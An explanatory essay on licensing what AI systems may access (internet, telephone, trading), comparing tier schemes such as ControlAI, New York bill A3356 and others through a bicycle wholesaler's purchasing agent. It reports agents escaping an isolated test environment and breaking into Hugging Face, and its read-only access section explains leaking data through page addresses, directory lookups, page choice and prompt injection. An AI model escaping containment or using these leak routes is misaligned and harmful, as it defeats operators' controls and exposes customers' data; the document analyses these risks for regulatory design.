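# Licensing and delay rules for what AI systems may do: internet, telephone and trading access, release of outputs, and containment levels

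## What does it mean to license what an AI system may do?

Governments license activities that can hurt bystanders, such as running a nuclear reactor or selling a vaccine. A licence is legal permission that a person or firm must obtain before starting an activity, and the authority that grants it can attach conditions, suspend it or revoke it. Most proposals to license artificial intelligence (AI) concern the building and release of models, the trained programs inside products such as ChatGPT. A smaller group concerns what a finished system may access and send out. Some would require a licence before an AI system could use the open internet, place telephone calls or trade on a market. Others would delay the release of the system or its outputs for a fixed time, or assign the system a containment level modelled on the safety levels of biology laboratories.

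### Capability and affordance

A model's capability is what it can do if someone gives it the means. An affordance is one of those means, such as a network connection, a telephone line, or a brokerage account.

Two copies of one model have identical parameters, the numbers fixed by training, and would get the same score on a written test of knowledge. One copy runs on a computer with no network connection and answers questions typed at the keyboard, so it can affect the world only through the person who reads its answers. The other has a web browser and the login details of a bank account, and can order goods, send messages and move money before anyone reads its output.

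Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI systems, give regulators terms for this difference in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any imaginable set of affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it can do right now with the affordances it has. If a system knows how to browse the web but has no internet connection, browsing is an absolute capability but not a contextual one. Its reachable capabilities also include whatever it could do after using its present affordances to get more of them. In the paper's example, a language model cannot add two six-digit numbers itself but can open a web page with a calculator on it, so adding them is a reachable capability.

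Capabilities that a system can acquire through access it already has are difficult for a licensing rule to cover. A system with a browser and a payment card might be able to sign up for an internet telephone service or open a trading account. A rule that licensed telephone lines and brokerage accounts but not browsing could therefore miss much of the access it was meant to control.

A rule can restrict capability, by limiting which models a company may train or release, or affordances, by limiting what anyone may connect a model to. The main advantage of restricting affordances is that a regulator can see whether a system has, for example, a telephone line. Dangerous capability is much harder to define. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, found no agreement on which capabilities would let an AI system escape human control, on their component skills,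 or on the level at which any of them becomes dangerous. Findings about capability also go out of date. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, point out that a regulator may clear a model and then discover that better prompting, further training or a new software tool has raised its capability above the threshold.

Stix and colleagues acknowledge that restricting a system's affordances also makes it less useful, and they expect commercial and strategic pressure to loosen such limits to grow. A much more advanced system might persuade people to give it more access, or get around the restrictions itself. Their case for restricting affordances rests on reasoning and a review of 40 published scenarios, not on trials of such restrictions. No affordance rule can prevent misuse of a stolen model, because the thief decides what to connect it to. Sharkey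 and colleagues treat capability and affordances as independent and want closer scrutiny as either increases, which seems right. They also recommend an audit whenever someone proposes to expand a system's affordances.

Access can also be partial. Stix and colleagues distinguish a system's affordances from its permissions, which are the developer's authorisations to use those affordances. A system may be able to open a social media site and read posts but lack permission to publish any. A public licence could be equally detailed, allowing a system to read posts but not publish them.

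A licence could also require human supervision. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes one system that has only a calculator but runs all day without supervision, and another that has many tools but stops to ask its user for direction. The calculator system has more autonomy but can do far less. A licence could therefore allow many tools on condition that a person approves each purchase.

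The literature does not use the terms "capabilities" and "affordances" consistently. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, a 2025 framework, classifies code execution under "capabilities" and a system's components and design under "affordances".

### Licence, registration, certification and liability

The law controls cars on public roads in four ways. The owner registers the car, a testing body certifies that the brakes work, the driver holds a licence, and whoever causes a crash pays for the damage. People often confuse these kinds of control when they talk about AI.

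Registration is a duty to declare a system or its operator to an authority, where the operator is the person or firm that runs the system and answers for what it does. Like a licence, registration often has to come before the activity starts, but an official can refuse a licence. Guha and colleagues liken registration to ticking a box, and reserve "licensing" for schemes in which the authority reviews and deliberates before it decides. In the United States, anyone who agrees to act as an agent of a foreign principal must register with the Department of Justice within ten days. Vaccines are licensed, so a company that wants to sell one has to submit its studies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), wait for an extensive review and sometimes admit inspectors. Official names are unreliable. Pesticide "registration" in the United States works as a licence, because it involves a cost-benefit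 evaluation before approval.

Registration costs less than licensing but is easy to ignore. Guha and colleagues cite a sample of clinical trials in which almost 55% broke the federal rules on reporting results. Late reporting could bring penalties of thousands of dollars a day, but officials had avoided imposing any.

A certificate is a statement, usually from an outside body, that a person or product meets a standard. It does not by itself make anything lawful or unlawful. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", which a third-party body would issue to developers to show other developers and AI systems how independently a given system behaves. Certification becomes similar to licensing when the law makes it a condition of use. For example, the European Union's AI Act requires systems that it classes as high-risk to undergo a conformity assessment before deployment (*Auditing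 of AI*, 2024).

Under liability, a court makes the responsible party pay after someone suffers a loss. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) lists the choice between preventing harm and responding to it first among its design questions for AI law. Liability leaves operators free to try things, which is an advantage where losses are small, provable and possible to compensate. Prior permission becomes attractive where liability works poorly, either because an error costs ten thousand strangers a few dollars each and few of them will sue, or because no payment can undo the damage.

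### Who would hold the licence

Curl and Rozenshtein identify seven kinds of actor that a rule on AI can target, from chip manufacturers to end users. For a rule about what a system may do, the plausible licence holders are the developer that trained the model, the operator that runs it, the individual system, and the human user who gives it a task.

Developers are the easiest to find, because few companies train the largest models. Guha and colleagues describe a proposal, from a group of researchers that included OpenAI staff, to require a licence to deploy advanced models widely and perhaps another to develop them. The development licence would be conditional on protection against theft and on risk assessments before training. A bill from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham would instead have licensed dominant platform companies, defined by monthly users and sales, whatever model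 they used. Any rule at this level has the weakness of treating all of a developer's customers alike. Curl and Rozenshtein argue more generally that interventions become blunter the further upstream they act.

The operator knows what the system is for. Stix and colleagues compare an AI system that transliterates archive documents for an army with one that helps it choose targets. Both could use the same model, but the hazard is very different, and only someone close to the use can tell the two apart. The operator also usually decides whether to give the system telephone access. Operators are therefore the natural holders of a licence for affordances, but licensing them would require a very large number of licences. Guha and colleagues worried about volume even for a registry of models, when the download site Hugging Face listed more than 120,000 of them.

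Licensing each system separately would be the most exact approach but also the most unusual in law, because software cannot pay a fine. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a registration scheme by Werbach, modelled on company law. Basic registration would give an AI system a unique identifier. Standard registration would add its function, its responsible deployer, the data it may access and its level of autonomy, and would offer legal protections to encourage deployers to sign up. A licence for an individual system would need much the same record, along with a rule for deciding when a copied or updated system still counts as the same one. Operators can copy software in seconds and developers update it constantly, and Guha and colleagues ask when an update is large enough to require a new application. The FDA has begun to deal with this problem for medical devices by letting a single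 approval cover a plan of limited future changes.

Licensing the human user resembles licensing drivers, or gun owners in the American states that require a safety course. It suits tools that a person steers but is less suited to systems that work unattended. It may miss some systems entirely because, as Feng and colleagues note, the "user" who sends a request to an AI system is now often another AI system.

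### Three levers

These rules use three kinds of control, singly or together. Permission to connect means that a system needs a licence to use the internet, a telephone line or a trading account. It is meant to limit how many people, machines and accounts one faulty or malicious system can reach. Delay before release holds back an output, or a whole new model, for a fixed time, because software can make and repeat a mistake faster than anyone notices it. A containment level sets the physical, technical and procedural barriers around a system according to its hazard, to prevent spread, for instance when a model leaks or copies itself to other machines. The case for each control is stronger when harm cannot easily be undone, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and money that has left an account is hard to get back.

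Sharkey and colleagues count the number of people a system interacts with among its affordances. On that view, publishing a model expands its affordances, as giving it a telephone line does, and is one of the largest such expansions possible.

### From licensing models to licensing actions

The current debate over AI licences goes back to 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a United States Senate subcommittee. He proposed an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away, according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. The Washington Times (2023) quoted him as saying the licences would cover "development and release of AI models above a threshold of capabilities".

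Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed AI licensing in a legislative framework on 8 September 2023. According to WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023), companies would have needed a licence to work on language models like OpenAI's GPT-4, and another for "high risk" applications such as face recognition. They would also have had to test models for potential harm before deployment, disclose failures afterwards and allow independent audits. People harmed by AI would have gained a right to sue. Anna Lenhart, who formerly led an AI ethics initiative at IBM, welcomed the plan but told the magazine she doubted whether one body could have the expertise to oversee everything from self-driving cars to housing.

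Both proposals aimed to control the model. The "high risk" applications came closest to a rule on conduct, but none of the conditions that WIRED listed dealt with what a system could connect to. Neither proposal became law. In May 2025 Altman told senators to keep doing what had worked and avoid a "silly mistake", and Fortune (2025) called this testimony worlds away from his earlier appearance. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for AI companies to share models with federal evaluators. A paper from the Hoover Institution notes that the order expressly rules out being read as authority for mandatory licensing.

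In early 2023 most people used a language model through a chat window, and it produced text for a person to read. By mid-2025 there were also commercial AI agents, which use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction at each step. Feng and colleagues cite Cognition's Devin, which writes software, and Google's Deep Research, which searches the web and compiles reports, along with research on agents that shop online. Besides asking what the model knows and what it will say, as with a chatbot, a regulator has to ask what accounts an agent holds and whom it can contact. Later work reflects this change. Stix and colleagues base their advice on affordances and permissions, and *Law at the Speed of AI* is about the legal standing of agents.

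### An example: the purchasing agent

We can compare the rules using a hypothetical wholesaler of bicycle parts that has twelve employees and about forty suppliers, several of them abroad. It runs an AI agent on a model rented from the large developer that trained it. The wholesaler is the operator, and its purchasing manager, who sets the agent's budget and targets, is the human user.

The agent has four jobs. Each morning it reads the suppliers' websites and compares prices and stock. It telephones the suppliers that do not post their prices and asks for quotes in a synthetic voice. The firm pays some bills in euros months after it orders, and a rise in the euro in the meantime would reduce its profit. The agent hedges against this by using an online broker to fix the price of euros for later delivery. At the end of the day it publishes a price list on the firm's website, and customers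 order from it.

An ordinary model can do all of these jobs, and each can go wrong differently. If the agent misreads a web page, the firm places a bad order. A fault in the calling routine could make the agent call the same small supplier two hundred times in an afternoon. If the agent enters a hedge with an extra zero, the firm still has a binding contract with the broker. The firm can correct a wrong price list within minutes, but some customers may already have ordered from it.

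## What would licence tiers for AI systems look like?

Whether the bicycle wholesaler would need a licence for its purchasing agent depends on how the law sorts AI systems. Most licensing schemes sort them into tiers, which are classes of systems or activities with the same permissions and conditions. Existing proposals mostly sort by the computation used to make a model, what the model can do, or the job it performs. Few use affordances such as a telephone line or a brokerage account, and none relies mainly on them. None of the schemes described here is in force.

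### Computing power: ControlAI's three licences

ControlAI is a non-profit that campaigns against developing superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans across most tasks. Its paper *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes turning national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that study and test advanced models, into regulators that grant three licences.

A developer would need a training licence for any model that takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications a computer performs, to train. The developer would have to submit a plan for reducing risks, including a procedure for shutting down a system whose risks prove unacceptable. Cloud companies and data centres would need a compute licence if their machines run at more than 10^17 FLOP per second. They would have to track their hardware and check who their customers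 are. Anyone building an application on a licensed model would need an application licence, which the regulator would grant automatically if the application did not significantly raise the model's capability.

A data centre at the threshold of 10^17 FLOP per second would need 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, to complete a training run at the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The compute licence would therefore cover many sites that could not train such a model on their own in a practical amount of time. Covering them makes sense if developers might split a run between sites, but the licence would also cover data centres that only run finished models.

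No licence could authorise certain things, even for models below the thresholds. These include superintelligence, AI systems that improve other AI systems, and access to outside networks on a scale the regulator considers unsafe. A developer that broke these prohibitions could lose its licences, have to delete its systems and face prosecution. The plan sets no fines or appeals procedure. ControlAI's American version suggests that fees from the regulated companies could fund the regulator, as they partly fund the FDA.

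Campaigners have also drafted outright bans. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* would prohibit the development of superintelligence and restrict its precursors. MLex (2026) reported in September that Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, was about to present it. Private members' bills of this kind very rarely become law (Out-Law News, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*). In the United States, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar) would combine a similar ban with a pause on advanced development until a federal regulator has rules and a process for reviewing models.

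### Use: New York's bill A3356

The New York State Assembly's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act*, bill A3356, is much more detailed. It covers any software that "autonomously performs functions traditionally requiring human intelligence" and requires a licence for high-risk systems. These are systems that can significantly harm people's liberty, finances, privacy, or physical or psychological interests, or that have significant implications for government, infrastructure or the environment. Ten functions always count as high-risk, including diagnosing patients and storing their records, steering vehicles, profiling people for targeted advertising, controlling water or electricity supplies, trading stocks, scoring credit, and assisting the decisions of any government agency. The government function is broad enough that a program ranking a town clerk's letters by urgency might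 well need a licence.

Most systems would need a licence once someone operates them, but autonomous weapons would need one before development begins. The bill defines the "operator" as the person who distributes a system and controls its development, which is closer to the usual meaning of "developer". If the code is publicly available, the platform that hosts it counts as the operator, so Hugging Face could be responsible for high-risk systems uploaded by its users. A licensed company would need a supplemental licence for each further high-risk system it developed.

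The application asks for names, addresses and known uses, but not for test results. New York's Secretary of State could refuse it after finding that the applicant's "ethics, experience, character and general fitness" did not deserve the community's confidence. After licensing, the Secretary would periodically examine each system's source code and results and make binding recommendations. A licensee would have to log every operation, keep the logs for ten years, store a backup of every version and be able to shut the system down. It would also need an ethics and risk board of at least five people, none of them its own officers or directors. The board would have to report each year on every possible use of the system, however unlikely, which nobody could do completely for a general-purpose model.

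The Secretary would also have to approve changes. An advisory council of four industry members and eleven state officials, chaired by the Secretary, could make non-binding recommendations about what a company should alter. If a company wanted to change how its system makes decisions or give it new functions, the Secretary would have thirty business days to answer, or sixty with an extension, and silence would count as approval. The review of a complete rewrite could take 180 business days, plus an extension of up to 180 days. Companies could make "updates" without approval, but the bill's definition of an update includes any change intended to increase functionality, which is hard to distinguish from adding a function.

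A larger gap is that these rules refer only to source code. A language model's behaviour depends mostly on its parameters, so a developer could greatly change it by retraining the model, without altering any of the code that the state had reviewed.

Grounds for revocation would include missed reports, unpaid fees, disobeying an order, any breach of the act, and knowingly letting an uncertified outside system integrate with the licensed one. For good cause, or where the public faced a substantial risk, the Secretary could suspend a licence for up to thirty days without notice or a hearing. The ordinary civil penalty would be capped at the offender's gain or the damage caused, whichever was greater. Deliberately "uncontaining" a high-risk system, which means letting its code spread beyond control, would be a class E felony, the lowest grade of felony in New York. Uncontaining a financial system,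 even through negligence, would be a class C felony, two grades higher. The bill does not explain why the leak of a trading program should be punished more severely than the leak of a program that runs a power station.

Part C of the bill adds nine ethical principles that bind everyone who develops or operates a high-risk system. One is that systems should serve a diverse range of users. Any breach of the act is a ground for revocation, so a company could lose its licence for failing to meet a standard it had no clear way to measure.

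Part D prohibits some systems, including those that manipulate people subliminally in harmful ways, obtain personal data illegally, or act as weapons without meaningful human control. It also prohibits predicting people's behaviour and then acting on the prediction in a way that compromises their liberty or financial interests "without legal justification". Credit scoring could fit that description, because a lender predicts who will default and turns some of those people away. The state can also license credit scoring, so whether a lender needed a licence or faced a felony charge might depend on the meaning of "without legal justification". Knowingly operating a prohibited system would be a class D felony. After a public hearing, the Secretary could authorise such a system for the state's own use or under the state's continuous oversight.

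The bill has made little progress. The New York State Assembly's *New York Assembly Bill A03356* (2025) lists Vanel, Blumencranz and Hyndman as sponsors and 27 January 2025 as the date of introduction. Vanel's earlier version, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2023), also never left committee, according to the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A8195*. Legilist's *A 3356* shows the current bill in the Assembly's Science and Technology Committee, with its latest action on 7 January 2026. LegiScan's *New York Legislature* lists the 2025–2026 session as adjourned sine die (with no date set for another sitting), so the sponsors would probably have to reintroduce the bill in 2027.

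### Capability and autonomy

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) sorts systems into tiers by how many of three properties they have to a high degree. A system has strong autonomy if it performs multi-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight. It has strong generality if it can do a wide range of tasks, including ones it wasn't specifically trained for, and strong intelligence if it matches human experts at what it does best. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is intelligent but narrow and not autonomous, so it is in tier 1. OpenAI's o3, a language model that reasons at length before it answers, is general and intelligent, so it is in tier 2.

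Tier 0 has no requirements. A tier 1 system needs a safety audit by the national authority of every country where people can use it. For tier 2, the developer must register before training and then get approval for a calculation showing that the risk of major harm is below a set level. For tier 3, an authority must approve the safety plan before training, and the developer must supply a formal verification, a mathematical proof that the system meets its specification and that people can always switch it off. A separate tier 4 bans any system that uses more than 10^27 FLOP in training, or more than 10^20 FLOP per second when running, until countries agree to lift the cap. The standards don't specify penalties or grounds for withdrawing approval.

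The Institute hopes that AI will soon be able to write programs along with proofs of their safety. Until then, tier 3 is close to a ban. Many of the AI agents on sale in 2026 would fall into it, because they run on general models more capable than o3 and complete long tasks without supervision. Regulators would put the purchasing agent in tier 3 if they judged the model underneath it, but they might call it narrow and put it in tier 2 if they judged only its four jobs.

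*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) addresses who may use a model and on what terms. Tier 1, for learning, consists of small models that anyone may use anonymously. Tier 2, for research and business experiments, adds registration, identity checks and monitoring as capability rises. Tier 3 consists of frontier systems, the most capable available. Only vetted organisations could use them, through a service that logs their activity and can cut off their access, and developers could not publish the parameters.

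Four axes determine the tier:

- **Capability**, which depends mainly on tests for dangerous abilities, with training compute as a minimum.
- **Autonomy**, on a scale from 0 to 4. A level 0 system only responds to prompts, a level 2 system carries out plans with human checkpoints, and a level 3 system works for long periods with authority to act in the outside world. At level 4 it can acquire resources or change its own deployment.
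- **Domain**, which raises the tier for fields such as aviation, defence and financial markets.
- **Usage and safety**, which combines the system's declared purpose with evidence of how safely it behaves.

The system takes the highest tier that any axis indicates, T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S), so a company could not put a powerful model into Tier 1 by calling it educational. Toh and Jain define breadth of access, X, on a scale from 0 for no access to 1 for anonymous downloads. X may not exceed a bound, B. This bound falls as capability, autonomy or the stakes of the domain rise, and it rises with demonstrated safety. They give no values for B, which leaves the hardest decision to the regulator. They would prefer independent evaluation bodies to assign the tiers. They set no penalties beyond loss of access, and they acknowledge that models leak and that some developers will publish regardless.

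A regulator could also cap an AI system's autonomy. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) defines a system's agency by how rigidly it keeps to its preferences, how far it proceeds without human input, and how persistently it pursues a goal past obstacles. The paper proposes measuring these properties with probes, simple classifiers that detect a property in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while working. One probe would measure a property such as persistence, and another would supply a direction in which to shift the activations. A controller would adjust the size of the shift until the measurement reached a chosen value between −1 and 1. With this "agency slider", regulators could require tests, set limits by industry and forbid any system above a fixed ceiling. Insurers could charge more for systems with more agency.

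Chen and colleagues had already used this technique to read and alter a language model's picture of its user's age, gender and education. Boddy and Joseph report no experiment on agency and say that their approach still needs testing. It is unclear whether anyone could lower a system's persistence without making it worse at its job, and anyone with a model's parameters could run it without the slider. An agency ceiling would also not restrict a system's affordances, so an agent that gives up easily could still place a hedge ten times too large if it had a brokerage account.

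### Licences for users and registers of agents

Some people propose licensing the user. Anyone using a system that the European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk might need an "AI driver's licence", which would require taking an online course of five to twelve hours and passing an exam. An international standards body would set the requirements, independent organisations would issue the licences, and companies would have to check that their users had one. Both users and companies could face penalties. An exam without a background check might make careless people more careful but would do little to stop malicious ones. Ordinary purchasing is not on the Act's high-risk list, so the wholesaler's manager would not need this licence.

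Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues for registration as a lighter alternative. For models, she builds on a proposal she made with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly in July 2023. Developers of frontier models would tell the government in confidence how much computation and data they used, where the data came from, what tests they ran and what they know about the model's capabilities and risks. They would not have to meet any standard. Hadfield thinks governments do not yet know enough to set one, and she describes current methods of probing models for dangerous behaviour as largely ad hoc and constantly shifting. If she is right, the numerical risk limits in the Future of Life Institute's tier 2 are also a long way off.

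The record of clinical trial reporting suggests that companies will ignore a register if nobody enforces it. Hadfield would penalise commercial buyers who fail to check that a model is registered, much as employers are penalised for not checking that a new employee may legally work. A customer's software might repeat the check each time it called the model. Customers would then have to stop using a model if its registration were suspended.

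Registering an agent would tie it to a person or company that others could sue. Hadfield compares this with company registers, which show where to deliver legal papers. The supplier who received two hundred calls could look up who was responsible, although registration would not have prevented the calls. She also expects legislators to write rules for agents' training and behaviour, and an authority could revoke the registration of any agent that broke them. Registration would then do most of what a licence does, but without anyone approving the agent in advance.

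### What each way of sorting gets wrong

Compute is the easiest basis for a tier because a regulator can know the figure before the model exists. But *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* argues that better hardware and algorithms keep reducing the cost of training a model to any given level, so a threshold would help for a few years at most. A compute tier also doesn't account for what the model is connected to.

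Sorting by capability also fails to account for a system's connections, and it relies on tests of one version of a model. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model, for less than $200 of computing. The original might pass a regulator's tests while the altered copies that people ran would fail them. ControlAI's application licences would have the same problem, because they depend on a licensed model staying much as it was when the regulator assessed it.

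Sorting by use works best for systems built to do one thing. A3356 requires a licence for software that stores patient records with some degree of autonomy. It does not list an agent that can browse, telephone and spend money for any purpose its user chooses, so the agent would come under the bill only if an official decided it could cause significant harm.

Affordance tiers would catch that agent. They would also put a simple program that phones patients with appointment reminders in the same tier as a highly persuasive sales agent, since both have telephone access. A model that could design a dangerous pathogen would be in the lowest tier if it had no network connection, even though a person could read and follow its instructions.

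Combining criteria helps, but the result depends on how a scheme combines them. The Future of Life Institute counts how many of three properties a system has, and gives trading bots as an example of one of them, strong autonomy. A narrow bot of ordinary skill has only that property, so it would be in tier 1. Toh and Jain's rule would put the same bot in Tier 3, because a single high score is enough. Their rule would miss fewer dangerous systems, but it would also put a lot of routine business software in the same tier as the most powerful models.

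### The purchasing agent under three schemes

Under ControlAI's plan, the developer of the model the wholesaler rents would need a training licence if training the model took more than 10^25 FLOP. The wholesaler would need an application licence, because it builds an application when it connects the model to a browser, a telephone line and a broker. If it had bought the agent ready-made, the seller would need that licence instead. Approval would probably be automatic, because a telephone line is an affordance and doesn't change the model's capability. Yet the telephone line makes the two hundred calls possible, and the brokerage account makes the mistaken hedge possible. A regulator that treated new tools as new capabilities would avoid approving them automatically, but it would have to review applications from many small firms.

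If the wholesaler were in New York, the answer under A3356 would depend mainly on the currency hedging. The bill's list includes systems that "facilitate" financial systems where errors could cause substantial economic harm, but it does not mention comparing prices, telephoning suppliers or publishing a price list. The bill comes closest to an affordance rule where it requires an outside system to hold its own licence before gaining high-risk capabilities by connecting to a licensed system. If the broker's trading platform held a licence, an agent that traded through it would probably need one too, or at least a state certificate of cybersecurity.

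It is unclear whether the wholesaler or the developer would have to apply for the licence. The bill forbids anyone to operate an unlicensed high-risk system, which describes the wholesaler, but its definition of "operator" describes the developer. If the wholesaler had to apply, it would need to find five outsiders for an ethics board despite having only twelve people itself, and might reasonably go back to hedging by hand.

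Toh and Jain's model would place the agent in Tier 3. The agent works all day with authority to buy, call and trade, which is level 3 on their autonomy scale. They assign at least Tier 3 to any system offered for autonomous operation. The wholesaler would have to pass vetting and accept logging of everything the agent did. If the purchasing manager approved each order, call and hedge, the agent would drop to level 2. It might then qualify for Tier 2 if it ran on a less capable model and the regulator did not count a small hedge as a financial market operation. Registration and an identity check could be enough for Tier 2.

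Depending on the scheme, the same agent might need no permission at all or a mathematical proof of safety.

| Scheme | Trigger | Who needs permission | Loss of permission and penalties | What the purchasing agent would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Training above 10^25 FLOP; hardware above 10^17 FLOP per second; applications built on licensed models | Model developer, data centre, application developer | Loss of licences, deletion of systems, prosecution | Application licence, probably automatic |
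| New York State Assembly, A3356 | Ten listed functions, or the ability to cause significant harm | The company behind the system, possibly also the firm that runs it | Revocation, immediate 30-day suspension, civil penalties, felony charges | Probably a licence if it hedges; perhaps nothing if it does not |
| Future of Life Institute | Number of strong properties among autonomy, generality and intelligence; compute caps | Developer | None specified | Formal verification by the developer in tier 3; a numerical risk limit in tier 2 |
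| Toh and Jain | Highest score for capability, autonomy, domain, or usage and safety | Users of the model | Loss of access | Vetted access in Tier 3 |
| Boddy and Joseph | Measured agency | Developer | No development or deployment above the ceiling; no penalties specified | A reading below the limit for its industry |
| User licence | Use of a high-risk system | Human user | Penalties for users and for companies that do not check | Nothing |
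| Hadfield | Frontier model or autonomous agent | Model developer; person or company behind the agent | Suspension or revocation; penalties for false disclosure and for buyers who do not verify | Registration without prior approval |

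## How could an AI system's access to the internet be restricted?

A regulator could choose among at least six grades of internet access, from no connection to an unrestricted one. Operators can already impose most of them with ordinary network tools such as firewalls. A licence that only allowed or refused access would be too crude to be useful. The purchasing agent, for example, needs to read the websites of about forty suppliers, not to contact every computer on the internet.

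### Six grades of access

At the lowest grade, the system has no internet connection. It can still write, calculate and analyse whatever a person gives it, and the person can act on its answers. Without help it can't attack other computers, send out data or copy itself elsewhere, but it also can't look up current prices. If the operator rents the model, the operator's questions reach it over the internet, so the rule needs careful wording. A workable rule would let those questions in and the answers out, but give the system no tool for opening connections itself. Isolation can also fail. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine recounts how, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face.

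An AI system could be given a stored copy of the web, which it can search without contacting anyone. For history, law or chemistry, this is almost as good as a live connection. Nobody outside sees the searches, so the system can't leak a secret through them, although a misleading page can still mislead it. The copy goes out of date, which rules out work that depends on current stock or news, but an ordinary program could refresh a small copy every morning.

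Read-only browsing lets the system open live pages to follow prices or check documentation, but not log in, buy or post. It is meant to stop the system from changing anything outside its own machine, such as by making a booking or sending a message. It also prevents the system from reading trade prices that a supplier shows only to logged-in customers.

An allow-list names the only destinations a system may contact, and a firewall blocks everything else. The system then can't download malicious software from an unlisted site or send data to one. Open-ended research becomes impossible, because nobody can list every useful site in advance. One careless entry can also defeat the restriction. If the list includes a file-sharing service where anyone can open an account, the system can leave a file there for a stranger to collect.

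With logged-in action on named sites, the system also holds accounts and can order, pay and publish. It can't do damage on other sites or sign up with a new supplier, but it can still place a mistaken order on a permitted site. Some accounts also let it act well beyond the site that provides them. With an email account, it can write to anybody and receive the links that reset passwords at other sites, so a regulator should probably treat email as close to unrestricted access.

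An unrestricted connection lets an AI system do anything a person could do online, including renting servers and opening accounts. Some useful jobs need this access, such as finding a manufacturer for a discontinued part. With no restrictions, protection against harm depends on the system's training, the defences of the sites it visits and liability afterwards.

The grades cannot be strictly ranked because they combine where a system may go with what it may do there. A system that can read any web page can contact far more strangers than one that can place orders with three suppliers. A licence would be clearer if it dealt with destinations and actions separately, for example by letting an agent read forty sites and post to one.

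### Why read-only access leaks

To open a web page, a computer has to send a request, and the request contains information. The obvious place to hide a message is the page's address, which can usually run to around 2,000 characters. Suppose a system holds a list of 300 customers at about forty characters each, or 12,000 characters. It could send out the whole list in six or seven requests by adding pieces of it to addresses on a site that an attacker controls. Even if the site replied that no such page exists, its log would already contain the customers' names.

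Blocking a website does not always prevent an AI system from leaking data to its owner. Before a computer contacts a site, it sends the site's name to a directory service to get its numerical address, and that request can reach a server run by the site's owner. A system could leak a customer's name by including it in the site name it looks up.

An AI system that isn't malicious can still leak data through prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a web page or message that a language model then takes as an instruction. Davis Wright Tremaine warns that bad actors could use it to make shopping agents disclose users' confidential information. Read-only browsing is enough for such an attack, because it lets the attacker get instructions in and data out.

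An operator can slow the leak by sending all requests through a filter that opens only addresses already listed in a public search index, so the system can't invent new ones. The system can still signal by choosing which page to open, but a choice among n pages conveys at most log₂(n) bits per request. An attacker who had published 256 pages in advance would receive 8 bits, or one character, per visit, so leaking the customer list would take 12,000 visits instead of six or seven. With a limit of 500 pages a day, that would take 24 days, which might be long enough for someone to notice. Keeping the customer list away from any system that browses would be safer still.

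An AI system limited to read-only browsing can still change things on the sites it visits. By convention, a plain request for a page should have no side effects, but some sites cancel a subscription or confirm a booking as soon as someone opens a link. Other sites require visitors to submit a form to run a search, so a filter that blocked every form submission would also block some ordinary reading.

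An operator may intend internet access to be "read-only", but the connection can still carry information out. A regulator licensing such access could therefore reasonably treat it as low-risk for a system with no secrets, but not for one that handles medical records.

### ControlAI's ban on outside access

Only one of the proposals for licence tiers, ControlAI's, deals directly with network connections. Under its heading "No Environmental Breakout", AI systems "must not be able to" escape the environments set for them. They also must not be able to reach outside networks, "even with authorisation", if the regulator judges the extent of that access "unsafe by design".

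ControlAI does not say whose authorisation it means. The natural reading is that consent from the operator, the user or the owner of the outside network would be no defence. This would be a large change, because permission usually distinguishes ordinary access to a computer from hacking.

The Hugging Face attack would be an easy case, since the agents had escaped their environment and had no permission. The words "even with authorisation" matter more for a company that gives ten million customers an agent with an unrestricted browser. Every customer has agreed, and each agent may be harmless alone, but a regulator could object to the scale. The purchasing agent also uses external networks, but a regulator is unlikely to consider forty parts suppliers an unsafe scope. The rule would probably not cover a model with no network connection that persuades an employee to send an email for it, because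 the employee is the one who uses the network.

ControlAI's rule is harder to apply to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Its penalties fall on developers, but the user of a downloaded model decides what to connect it to. Either the developer is held responsible for connections it never made, or the rule doesn't cover those connections.

The phrase "must not be able to" is also a problem because it prohibits an ability rather than conduct. A model that is good at breaking into computers might violate the prohibition as soon as it had any connection, however it used that connection. ControlAI may intend this for the most capable systems. An AI Safety Board, helped by scientific advisers, would define the main thresholds and could order the shutdown of a model or application, but the plan offers no test for an unsafe degree or scope. Access stays lawful until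 the regulator objects, whereas a licence would require operators to get approval first. Grades like the six above would at least tell operators in advance what they could connect.

### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has the opposite worry, that large websites will shut agents out. DLA Piper's *Senator Warner's discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026) reports that he released a discussion draft of his bill on 29 June 2026. The U.S. Senate's official record, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), shows that he introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July and that it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Davis Wright Tremaine describe it as pending there. Their account of the bill has the same main parts as the June draft, though details may have changed.

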